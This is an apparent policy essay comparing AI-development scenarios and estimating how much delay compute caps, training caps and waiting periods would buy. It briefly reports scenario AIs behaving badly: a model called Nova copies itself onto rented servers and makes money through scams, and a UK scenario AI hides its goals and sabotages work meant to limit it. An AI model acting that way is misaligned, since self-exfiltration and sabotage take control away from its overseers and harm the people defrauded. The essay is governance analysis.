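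Nobody from the project answered the reader's point under the announcement, but the merged national project in Plan B is close to nationalization, although the president creates it to fight China. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that several companies in one country are a monopoly waiting to happen, because the government could nationalize them all and leave one man in control of every AI. Plan A spreads frontier companies across many countries partly for this reason. This is an argument against nationalization, but it doesn't explain why an American president in 2029 would refrain from it, and the reader's point about election campaigns seems strong. A president could also take over the companies first and then negotiate with China as their owner. This might make the speed easier to control but the concentration of power much worse.

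In the story, almost nothing important happens inside the United States until China agrees. Kokotajlo now thinks this may have been a mistake, because he thinks a deal is more likely once the United States has a good version of it at home, and there is plenty of domestic demand for regulation. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the government might start with American companies and try to extend the rules abroad afterward. It could begin with a temporary pause, then limit how much computing power companies use for research or make them wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Slowing American companies would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

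Richard Ngo made a related criticism, which Kokotajlo thinks may be right: talking so much about the race with China may strengthen the belief that there is a race worth winning, even though the plan's authors think the winner would probably lose control of its AI. Kokotajlo replies that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so the plan addresses them in those terms.

Other critics doubt that the two governments could agree on terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would like the deal because it gets access to algorithms and time to catch up, but that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. The best defense of the deal is that the lead is worth little if it ends in AI that nobody controls, but this will persuade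 only a president who already believes it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog added that China could sign and cheat, and would benefit from the American slowdown even if its secret project failed.

China's leaders and its people may also have conflicting interests. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Plan A would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but weaken the leaders who have to sign it. Someone replied that those leaders would be in greater danger if the United States won the race, since they could lose their power or their lives. The same person added that the leaders don't seem to see AI that way yet, so their cooperation depends on Beijing as well as Washington changing its mind.

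The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip factories also doubted that governments could control research, even after agreeing to. The commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its model subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it makes any headway, European and American companies have probably copied the method. The commenter guessed that such oversight could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusted governments much more to control physical objects. This is probably the most serious practical objection, because even governments that agree on a speed for AI need officials who can recognize a dangerous advance and stop it in time.

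### Four ways of governing AI

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, covered many of the same topics fourteen months before Plan A. They also belong to the MIRI team behind the treaty. They describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and how the world could move from one to another, but give no dates or detailed story.

Barnett and Scher start from Light-Touch, a scenario that resembles the world of 2025. Company executives and boards decide how fast to go, and governments at most help with security. The companies race one another, so capabilities keep advancing quickly. Barnett and Scher don't think this can last, because governments will step in once private companies can build things that threaten national security. Governments might take control of development or start building the means to stop it. Foreign governments might also become frightened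 enough to threaten sabotage.

In the US National Project, the American government takes charge and races to superintelligence, probably by automating AI research first, while trying to keep the technology away from China and terrorists. Barnett and Scher take the idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the project succeeded and its AI somehow turned out to be aligned, the United States could shut down every competitor and set the speed for the whole world. If the government realized in time that the project was too dangerous, it could turn toward an international halt instead. Barnett and Scher leave the question of how it would realize this for further research.

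In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, the great powers threaten to sabotage any project they consider dangerous, and fear keeps all of them below some level of capability without an agreement on speed. The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described in 2025. The arrangement works only while each country can see what the others are doing and can strike before a rival gains a decisive advantage. Such close monitoring might require so much cooperation that the countries would end up with something like a formal agreement.

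Barnett and Scher favor a trajectory they call Off Switch and Halt, in which governments first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI everywhere. Building these means would not itself slow development, so people who disagree about the danger could still support it. If enough of them later became worried, governments would use the switch to halt frontier development, possibly for decades. The world could reach this trajectory directly or from any of the other three. Barnett and Scher mostly leave open how development would resume, though they mention a single international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

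They call the other three trajectories reckless, but by their own ratings a slower trajectory is not always safer. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under Light-Touch and medium under the Threat of Sabotage, but the risk of war as medium under Light-Touch and high under the Threat of Sabotage. These ratings are judgments, but it makes sense that a slowdown that depends on countries threatening each other would be more dangerous than one those countries had agreed to.

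Plan A falls between these categories. It needs nearly all the machinery of an Off Switch, but its governments use that machinery mainly to keep AI development going at a speed they choose.

The years in the table are Lifland's estimates of the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that could take over the world.

| Branch | Who decides | Measure | Resulting speed | Predicted or recommended |
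|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | US and China, then most countries | Audited chips, rising capability ceiling, pause at expert level | About 6 years | Recommended; 3–15% likely |
| Plan B | US president | Sabotage of China, merged US project | About 2–3 years | Neither; 8–15% likely |
| Plan C | Leading US company | Spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | Neither; 10–20% likely |
| Plan D | US companies | Almost none | About 1 year | Predicted as most likely, at 25–50% |
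| Plan S | US and China, then most countries | Ban on large training runs and algorithm research | At least 10 times slower than before | Neither, but possibly better than Plan A |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Council led by US and China | Compute cap, research ban | Halt, possibly for decades | Recommended |
| Off Switch and Halt | Governments jointly | Means to stop AI, then a moratorium | Unchanged at first, then a halt | Recommended |
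| US National Project | US government | State-led race | As fast as possible | Neither; rejected as reckless |
| Light-Touch | Company executives and boards | Little regulation | Fast | Likely in the short term; rejected |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival governments | Threats against dangerous projects | Slow while the threats work | Somewhat likely; rejected |

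## Whether speed should be an input or a result

In *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, somebody chooses how fast AI develops. Governments and international organisations mostly plan with scenarios whose writers set a speed in advance and ask readers how they would cope with it. Capability pace (how fast the abilities of the most advanced AI systems improve over calendar time) is an exogenous driver in these scenarios, meaning that no actor in the story controls it. In *AI 2027* it is at least partly a policy outcome, a result of choices by laboratories or governments.

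A ministry that reads about four possible speeds will try to prepare for all of them, but if it reads about a committee vote, it may try to influence the vote. Both responses are sensible, and which is better depends mostly on who is reading. The main published scenario sets mix causes that nobody controls with causes that some of their readers control, so it is hard to tell which response suits a scenario.

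### Where the differences in speed come from

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which AI progress after 2025 stalls, slows, continues at its recent rate or accelerates. They illustrate these speeds by extending a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can finish at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In the stalled scenario, the length doubles once more and then stops growing, leaving it at four hours in mid-2030. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, the length reaches two days by then. It reaches 24 days if the trend continues, and more than a month if each doubling comes 10% faster than the last.

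The stalled scenario is already out of date. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK's Government Office for Science wrote for government departments, reports that METR put the figure at about 12 hours in February 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario assumed.

Hobbs and colleagues explain the four speeds mainly by technical causes, such as how much larger models improve, whether data and energy run short, and how much AI helps to build its successors. For each scenario, they add that the same speed could result from changes in investment, public attitudes, or policy that "deliberately or unintentionally" has that effect. The stalled scenario can therefore result from either a physical limit or a government ban, and is otherwise identical in both cases. This is odd, because the two causes would leave governments in very different positions. A ban would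 require inspectors to look for hidden data centres, which a physical limit would not, and the old speed could return when the ban ended.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for governments, includes a shorter version of the four scenarios (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). This version keeps the technical causes and the possible fall in investment but omits the sentences about policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues mention elsewhere in the chapter that export controls and differing regulations could hold back development, but a minister who reads only the scenarios will find no action a government could take to bring about any of the four speeds.

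The British set has five scenarios at three speeds, and the causes vary even between scenarios with the same speed. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power is scarce, current designs reach their limits and there is too little good data about specialised work. Progress slows just as much in Open Frontier, but the cause is geopolitical conflict, with export controls and fighting in East Asia cutting the supply of chips. In the fastest scenario, Take-Off, AI automates AI research. The United States and China are also racing, but the Government Office for Science uses the race to explain why people neglect safety and adopt AI in a hurry, not why AI progresses so fast.

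The two middle scenarios are a good test of whether policy changes anything. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead allied countries to agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, while in Transformation Economy countries hardly cooperate at all. Yet AI can do nearly the same things in both. The Government Office for Science is therefore assuming that serious international standards would barely slow AI development. That may be right for standards about testing, but it could not be right for a capability ceiling, which none of the scenarios includes.

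*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives policy a larger role. It sorts its scenarios by whether automated research makes capabilities grow quickly and by whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the technology. Plateau and Big AI are the gradual scenarios, while Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off are the fast ones. Each of the five scenarios has two endings.

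In Diplomacy, a model called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams. The American president calls for a pause in deployment. A safety-minded company later asks the United States and China to ban all models above a certain capability, including those used only inside companies. Both leaders refuse and agree instead to keep more capable models from the public. In one ending, Licensed utopia, a treaty then sets a capability ceiling that its members review every year and can raise by a supermajority. In the other, Unstable pause, only public release is paused, and capabilities keep accelerating inside the companies.

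Policy has less effect on speed in the other scenarios. In Arms race, China proposes a pause in military AI, and the United States refuses because nobody could verify it. Progress slows by choice in one ending of Take-off, but only in 2032, when AI systems already run most of the world. The two endings of Plateau depend on whether one enormous training run works, a technical matter that nobody in the story controls.

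The Centre for Future Generations built these stories from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and then discarded those it found implausible or less useful. Some questions are about technology, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold. Others are about decisions, such as whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, sign a binding agreement to restrict development. The method treats both kinds alike. The Centre also discarded every world in which the United States and China race but AI never learns to automate AI research, on the grounds that AI would not then become a national security priority. This leaves out races that fail, such as one in which both governments spend heavily and then run into a data shortage.

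### Reasons to take speed as given

Most people who use scenarios cannot change how fast AI develops. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train has to treat that speed as given. A scenario in which a committee vote in another country determines the speed may interest the hospital's managers, but it gives them no new options.

Most users of AI scenarios cannot influence the speed of AI development, but the most important ones can. The OECD's members include the United States, which designs the leading AI chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to print them. If every government with influence over the supply chain plans as though speed were outside its control, none of them will consider what they could do together.

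Another argument is that a good plan should work at any speed. Better cyber defence, for example, is worth having whether AI improves slowly or quickly. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which came before the current British set, presents scenarios as a way to find a course of action that holds up under a range of conditions. Bengio and colleagues call planning across several scenarios essential, because governments could either underestimate fast progress or overreact to advances that never become useful.

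But some speeds may defeat every plan. In the British Take-Off scenario, the leading AI system has hidden goals, controls critical systems and sabotages work that might limit it. A retraining scheme that does well in the Slow Burn scenario would be almost irrelevant there. If a plan fails at one speed, and somebody can make that speed less likely, the plan should include doing so. Some researchers would add that organisations take years to adopt AI however capable it is, so a plan could cope with every pace of AI progress and still fail because it misjudged adoption.

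I expect scenario writers to care most about clarity. If a scenario combines slow AI progress, a treaty in force and few job losses, a reader cannot tell whether the treaty helped or the technology fell short of expectations. Leaving policy out of the scenario avoids this confusion and lets the reader add one policy at a time.

Even a scenario described only as "progress continues" depends on choices. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. They put the computing cost of one such run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Boards have to approve that spending, and governments have to allow the power plants. An author who wants to separate choices from uncertainties has to list the choices that each speed depends on.

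Diplomacy is probably another reason. Delegations from nine governments contributed to the OECD paper, and they would be unlikely to approve a scenario in which one of those governments makes a disastrous decision.

### Reasons to treat speed as a choice

People already influence how fast AI capabilities advance, whether they mean to or not. Bengio and colleagues say that uncertainty about future investment is a major reason future capabilities are uncertain, and that companies may cut spending sharply if revenue is disappointing. Governments influence the pace through export controls and decisions about electricity and water. Hobbs and colleagues mention a data centre project in Chile that stopped temporarily over concerns about its water use. Few actors make these decisions, since by one estimate a single AI company can own between 10% and 40% of the world's data centre AI chips.

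Influencing the speed of AI development is still very different from setting it. Investors respond to returns, which depend partly on how well the technology works. Export controls may affect who leads more than how fast the leader moves, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a competitive system despite them at a fraction of its Western rivals' costs. Hobbs and colleagues consider both the direction and the size of such effects uncertain. When the speed results from thousands of decisions, hardly any of them made with speed in mind, people collectively produce it, but no one person chooses it. This seems a good objection to stories in which one vote settles everything, but it is weaker against a scenario in which the largest governments act together.

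Those who think a scenario should treat the speed of AI progress as a result of people's decisions also worry that treating it as an input makes racing look inevitable. If powerful AI will arrive in 2029 whatever anyone does, the only question left is who gets it first. The fast scenarios of the British government and the Centre for Future Generations could easily give readers that impression.

However, nobody seems to have tested whether readers do draw this conclusion, and they can also reach it when a scenario treats speed as a choice. If speed is a choice, a rival can choose to go faster, as the executives in *AI 2027* argue when they oppose slowing down. Treating speed as a choice makes it possible to discuss a slowdown but doesn't make one look safe.

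The best reason to treat speed as a result may be that a government cannot use scenarios whose speed is an input to decide whether to slow down. An official who wanted to know what harm a two-year slowdown would do might compare Slow Burn with Augmented Growth. Slow Burn contains a market crash in 2028, cuts to safety research and a stronger China. Much of this happens because the technology disappointed investors, so the official would be attributing the effects of a failed technology to caution. A deliberate slowdown might cause none of these events, and might come with more safety research instead of less.

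Someone who defends treating speed as an input can fairly reply that the official should study the slowdown separately and then apply it to each speed in turn. Researchers in other fields have worked out how to do this.

### One variable for three users

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then at the research organisation RAND, described a scheme called XLRM in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It belongs to robust decision making, a method for finding plans that do acceptably well in many futures instead of very well in the most likely one. Each letter stands for a list that the analyst draws up:

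- **X:** external uncertainties, which the decision-maker cannot control
- **L:** policy levers, which the decision-maker can use
- **R:** relationships, meaning how the levers and uncertainties produce outcomes
- **M:** measures for judging those outcomes

The analyst then runs a plan through many combinations of the uncertainties, finds the conditions in which it fails, and looks for a combination of levers that fails less often. The scheme requires specifying who makes the decision, which the AI scenario sets often leave vague.

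Washington can slow the growth in computing power used for the world's largest training runs by restricting chip exports, refusing permits for data centres or passing a law that caps the size of training runs. But even Washington is uncertain about some related matters, such as how many chips China can make for itself and how much more capable a model becomes with ten times the computing power.

For a single laboratory, speed is only partly a lever, because its managers decide the size of their own training runs but not those of competitors. If the laboratory is a year ahead and stops, the frontier stops for up to a year, until a competitor catches up. If it is two months ahead, the frontier stops for about two months. After that, speed moves from the L list to the X list, because the pause has used up the lead that gave the managers influence over it.

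For Slovenia, the growth of the largest training runs is an external uncertainty. It can control things such as how fast its ministries adopt AI, how much it spends on cyber defence and how it votes in the European Union. Size alone does not determine what a country can influence, since the Netherlands is also fairly small but could slow the supply of chips by restricting exports of its chipmaking machines.

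If the US government puts the speed of AI on its X list (external uncertainties), it will spend money preparing for the results of its own decisions as if someone else had made them. Slovenia would make the opposite mistake by putting speed on its L list (policy levers), because its plan would then depend on a decision it cannot make. The OECD's four speeds therefore suit Slovenia quite well and the United States badly, although both are members.

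The scheme also explains why the Government Office for Science leaves new British government policies out of its scenarios but includes everyone else's. This is correct for a British department, because its own policies belong on the L list and including them in the scenarios would count them twice. American export controls, by contrast, belong on the X list. The office then asks departments whether their proposals make any of the scenarios more likely. This is reasonable, since Britain has some influence over the outcome, but it means that a plan, once in place, may change the background it was tested against. An American official would have to move many items from one list to the other before using the British scenarios.

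### What climate modellers keep apart

Climate researchers had a similar problem. Future emissions depend on climate policy as well as on population, economic growth and technology. If a scenario mixes them all, researchers cannot tell what the policy achieved.

They solved this by writing the two parts separately. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five accounts of how the world might develop over this century without new climate policy. One, for instance, describes a turn towards sustainability, and another describes regional rivalry. Modellers take each account as a baseline and ask what policies would keep warming below a chosen level. They can then compare the same target in different worlds, or different targets in the same world.

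Even when a scenario separates the baseline from the policy, the baseline can make some policies unachievable. In the world of regional rivalry, none of the modelling teams found a way to limit warming to about 2°C, because countries in that world cooperate too little and too late.

The Centre for Future Generations names these pathways among its models. It followed them in placing AI within wider patterns of inequality and government capacity, but did not adopt their separate policy layer. The OECD's scenarios would be easier to convert. This would require removing policy from the causes of each speed, describing how suspicious the great powers are of each other, and then asking what it would take to slow AI development in each scenario.

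The comparison with climate scenarios has limits. Climate policy changes population and income slowly, so a baseline remains usable for years. AI policy may change the baseline within months, because AI systems do a growing part of the research. It is also hard to say what AI development would look like without policy, because export controls and subsidies have shaped it for years. Climate modellers avoid this difficulty by assuming no *new* policy, and AI scenario writers could do the same.

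Readers also tend to mistake a baseline for a forecast. For years, many people described the highest of the standard emissions scenarios as "business as usual", although it was meant to represent the high end of the range. The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Nature* in 2020. Readers could also mistake an AI scenario without a slowdown for a forecast, and in this case the mistake might help to make the scenario come true.

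### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published scenario can influence the decision it describes. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a story in which the White House helps decide whether to slow down. The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to become a shared baseline for the whole British government. That would make departments more consistent, but it may also lead all of them to treat speed as fixed if the scenarios encourage it.

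Publishing a forecast can make the outcome more or less likely. Suppose a forecast of a race frightens governments, so that the real chance of a race is 90% minus half the published chance. Publishing 90% would lower the real chance to 45%, making the forecast wrong, but publishing 60% would be correct because the real chance would then be 60%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast of this kind exists under fairly general conditions, chiefly that people's reactions do not jump as the forecast changes. That same year, Herbert Simon reached a similar result for election forecasts.

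More troublingly, there may be more than one correct forecast. Suppose that each of two governments will race only if it expects the other to. If everyone reads that a race is 90% likely, both governments prepare for one and it probably happens, but if everyone reads that it is 10% likely, both hold back. Either forecast would turn out to be accurate, so forecasters can't use accuracy to choose between them, and whichever one they choose helps to bring about the outcome it predicts.

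This problem affects some parts of a scenario more than others. Publishing a prediction can change how much people invest in AI, but it will not change how much useful text exists on the internet. In one ending of Plateau, a huge training run disappoints, and a chief executive's off-hand remark about a possible "AI winter" makes the headlines. Shares in AI companies plunge and funding dries up. Even a forecast about speed that seems purely technical can therefore affect the speed of AI development by influencing investors.

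A scenario with a branch point can warn people about an outcome without being proved wrong when the warning works, provided its authors keep claims about what a decision would cause separate from predictions of the decision itself. For example, the claim "if the committee votes to race, it will lose control of its AI" can remain true even if the committee reads it and votes the other way, but a prediction that the committee will vote to race would then be false. Authors still have to decide whether to publish the odds of the vote, and neither choice is neutral, because readers will guess the odds if they are left out.

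### Attainable speed and the speed people use

A scenario can combine the two designs. Technology sets an attainable speed, which is how fast AI could improve if everyone tried as hard as they could. Policy sets the share of that speed that people use. Capability pace is the attainable speed multiplied by that share.

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. A speed of 1 means that AI improves as fast as it did in 2025.

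| Attainable speed | All of it used | Half used | A quarter used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (technology disappoints) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 (trend continues) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 (AI automates research) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

AI improves at its 2025 rate in two of these cases. In one, the trend continues and nobody holds back. In the other, AI could improve four times as fast, but people use only a quarter of that speed. The OECD would put both under "progress continues", and a school or hospital could treat them as the same for a while. A government should distinguish them, because in the second case the speed could quadruple if an agreement collapsed, and anyone looking only at the current pace would miss that danger.

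The table also shows when a decision about speed matters most. In the bottom row, four years' worth of progress takes one year at full speed and four years at a quarter of it. In the top row, the same progress takes eight years even if nobody slows down, which may already be enough time to study the risks. So a scenario writer who expects the technology to disappoint soon has little reason to build a story around a branch point, while one who expects automated research has a very good reason to. Much of the disagreement over the two designs may be about which row describes the world.

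The multiplication is too simple in one respect, because the attainable speed depends on past choices. A laboratory that keeps its best model out of its own research slows this year's progress and also has weaker models to help with next year's. Companies that add chips during a slowdown, as in *AI 2040*, instead raise the attainable speed while the actual speed stays low. An author could handle both effects by recalculating the attainable speed for each year of the story.

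It is harder to measure how fast a laboratory could go if it chose to. If its models improve slowly, outsiders may not know whether it is showing restraint or has run out of ideas, and its managers would rather claim restraint. Bengio and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of algorithmic innovation and how well AI does on real-world tasks. That would help, but a government would probably also need to see inside the laboratories.

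The Centre for Future Generations comes closest to this design, perhaps without intending to. In both Diplomacy and Arms race, the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 3.25 times a year, and the automation of AI research follows the same path until 2027. Then, in Diplomacy, an accident turns governments towards cooperation and growth in computing power slows sharply, while in Arms race secret state-backed projects push ahead. Because the technology is roughly the same in both stories and the politics differ, comparing them shows more about the effect of policy than comparing either with Plateau would.

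Even this pair does not show what a deliberate decision to slow down would achieve, because the accident causes the slowdown, and the sharpness of the slowdown is an assumption. Filling in the table's columns with real numbers would require estimates of how much of the attainable speed each measure would remove.

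## How much delay each measure buys

A decision to slow down changes how fast AI capabilities advance only if it constrains the research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes two ways a policy can do this. It can reduce the computing power available for training and experiments, or the work done by human and AI researchers. It can also require a safeguard that makes developers use these inputs less efficiently, as when OpenBrain in *AI 2027* makes Safer-1 reason in readable English.

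Developers will try to make up for whatever they lose. A company with fewer chips can choose its experiments more carefully, and a company that isn't allowed to use its newest model can use the previous one.

Most of the published estimates of delay come from the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of how computing power, algorithms and AI researchers speed each other up. A policy's delay is the difference between the dates the simulation gives with and without it. Progress in the baseline, without the policy, is very fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that AI would probably fully automate AI research during 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down.

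### Caps on computing power for research

This kind of compute cap limits the share of its chips that a company may use to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean suggest a limit of 15%. The cap covers training, experiments, data generation and running AIs that do research, so it reduces nearly every input to AI progress except human work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

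In their example of a company without a cap, 64% of computing power goes to making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. Lowering the 64% share to 15% would leave less than a quarter of the computing power for this research. But a cap on the share does not stop the total from growing. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), presents a variant of the AI Futures Model in which computing power grows by about 180% a year. After about seventeen months at that rate, the capped company would have as much computing power for research as it had before the cap. A cap on the absolute amount would be much stricter.

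Companies could get around the cap by doing research on somebody else's chips or by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen (2026) warn on the proposal's website that both can happen without anyone meaning to lie. They want each company to log every job it runs, publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap might really be using 21%.

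In August the AI Futures Project proposed a similar policy with minimums instead of a cap. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. They could get around this limit by buying training data that an outside firm had generated with their models. The proposal would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers do with their models. It would also require them to publish their safety research, so that they would not benefit from hiding capabilities research in the safety budget.

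Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety may not delay capabilities on its own. A company that has to use a quarter of its chips for safety can take them from serving customers rather than from capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this choice and finds that capabilities are delayed only if the chips come from capabilities research.

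Gan's more surprising result is that the delay adds little safety. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking chips from customers for safety research, mostly at the start, lowers that chance to 51% in the model. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. If the original risk is 25%, taking chips only from customers lowers it to 14%.

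This depends on how much safety researchers can learn from having more chips. Some of their work needs a lot of computing power, for monitoring as well as experiments. But if researchers mostly need time to understand a strange result, or to watch a new model's behavior over several months, extra chips are a poor substitute for a slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on the safety work. Gan's figures will therefore not persuade anyone who shares that view, but they are a good reason to ask for safety computing power whether or not a slowdown is possible.

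### Caps on training

A training cap limits the number of operations a developer may use to train a single model, as in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how developers can make up for such a limit. They can spend more of their operations on reasoning training, which often improves a model more per operation than other kinds of late-stage training. They can also distil a model, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one, or give a model better tools once it is in use.

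Developers under a compute cap can also find better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power it took to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All were in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to stop this sort of innovation. But among the innovations that needed substantial resources, the computing power required doubled every year, so a fixed cap should block more of them over time.

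Limits on computing power look much more effective in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They forecast how slower growth in companies' spending on chips would affect the time horizon, which is the length of software tasks that AI can finish half the time. The same reasoning applies if a government causes the slowdown.

Their model has two steps. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which also need chips, and new ideas get harder to find. After a while, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computing power. If companies keep dividing their chips between training and experiments in the same proportions, the two steps combine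 into one equation:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research computing power

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon rises with effective compute to the power of 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes it about 2.8 times longer. An appendix gives about 0.95 for the effect of experimental computing power on algorithms. Together these make c about 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89. If computing power grew fourfold a year, the time horizon would then double about every seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025. If computing power only doubled each year, half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, doubling the time horizon would take nearly fourteen months.

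To test the first step, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of computation. They took several sizes of model from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and plotted time horizon against training computation, both on logarithmic scales. The points should fall on straight lines with the same slope, and they roughly do, though the lines flatten a little at the top. The shared slope explains 91% of the variation within each group of models, or 95% after a correction for models trained on more or less data than their size called for. The test covers only two families, and the researchers do not call it decisive. It also does not address the second step, on which the case for capping computing power mostly rests.

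They also estimated from the trend that algorithms have been improving by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37. A cap on training operations would be a serious obstacle if the true rate is near the bottom of that range, but hardly noticeable if it is near the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending, in which computing power grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI that can do a month-long task half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed. The flattening in the data would make the delays even longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

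These are large delays for a slowdown that leaves computing power growing, but Whitfill and colleagues get them by assuming that chips are the only bottleneck. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computing power then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change a lot, because enough of them might improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. The AI Futures Project worries about this possibility, which the model rules out. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI labour already matters more than the model allows, and a government that relied on the model would overestimate how long its cap would delay progress.

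Postponing a training run delays dangerous capabilities less than capping its size does. Lifland reports that if a company delayed one pretraining run by six weeks and continued the rest of its research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later in the median simulation. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The result makes sense because researchers keep improving their algorithms during the six weeks, so the postponed run starts with better ones.

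### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts the quality of the AI researchers using a company's chips, but not the number of chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed one to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could later make the period much longer. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

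Lifland used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much these rules would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
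| 60–90 day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| 60 day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap on research computing power | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

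Lifland calls the assumptions behind the 60–90 day figures generous. They assume the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities." Under that wording, a company could make a series of modest upgrades, none significant alone, and use each one immediately. The 14-day estimates also assume that the company keeps following the rule throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI research speeds up, even when competition gets intense.

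Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions, and he describes their uncertainty as high. The simulation is very sensitive to some of its assumptions. ronbodkin thinks AI will be slow to learn research judgement where results are hard to measure, such as judging whether an improvement on a test will carry over to real work. In the AI Futures Model, this kind of judgement improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When ronbodkin lowered that to half a standard deviation, the arrival of AI that outdoes top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. That twenty-month shift is four times the longest waiting-period delay in the table.

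The sources agree more on why the delays are short. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working with the best model the company has already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one.

A simple calculation shows how much research speed a company loses by using an older model. Suppose its progress multiplier is m and doubles every D months. If the company has to use models that are W months old, its usable multiplier is

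m × 2^(−W/D)

With a doubling time of six months, a two-week wait (W = 0.5) leaves 2^(−1/12), or 94%, of the multiplier. A three-month wait leaves 2^(−1/2), or 71%. A company's multiplier of 10 would drop to 9.4 or 7.1, respectively.

A waiting period slows AI development more when AI is improving faster. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier doubles between August and September 2027. At one doubling a month, a two-week wait would leave 71% of the multiplier, and a three-month wait would leave an eighth. The AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can accept a waiting period, expecting it to hardly affect them.

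The formula leaves out how delays build up. The usable multiplier is the one the company had W months ago, so if the newest models kept improving on their original schedule, research would run only W months late. But slower research also postpones the next model, which postpones the one after that. The simulated delays fit this pattern. A 14-day wait delays the automation of AI research by about two weeks, and delays AI that can do most white-collar work by about four weeks.

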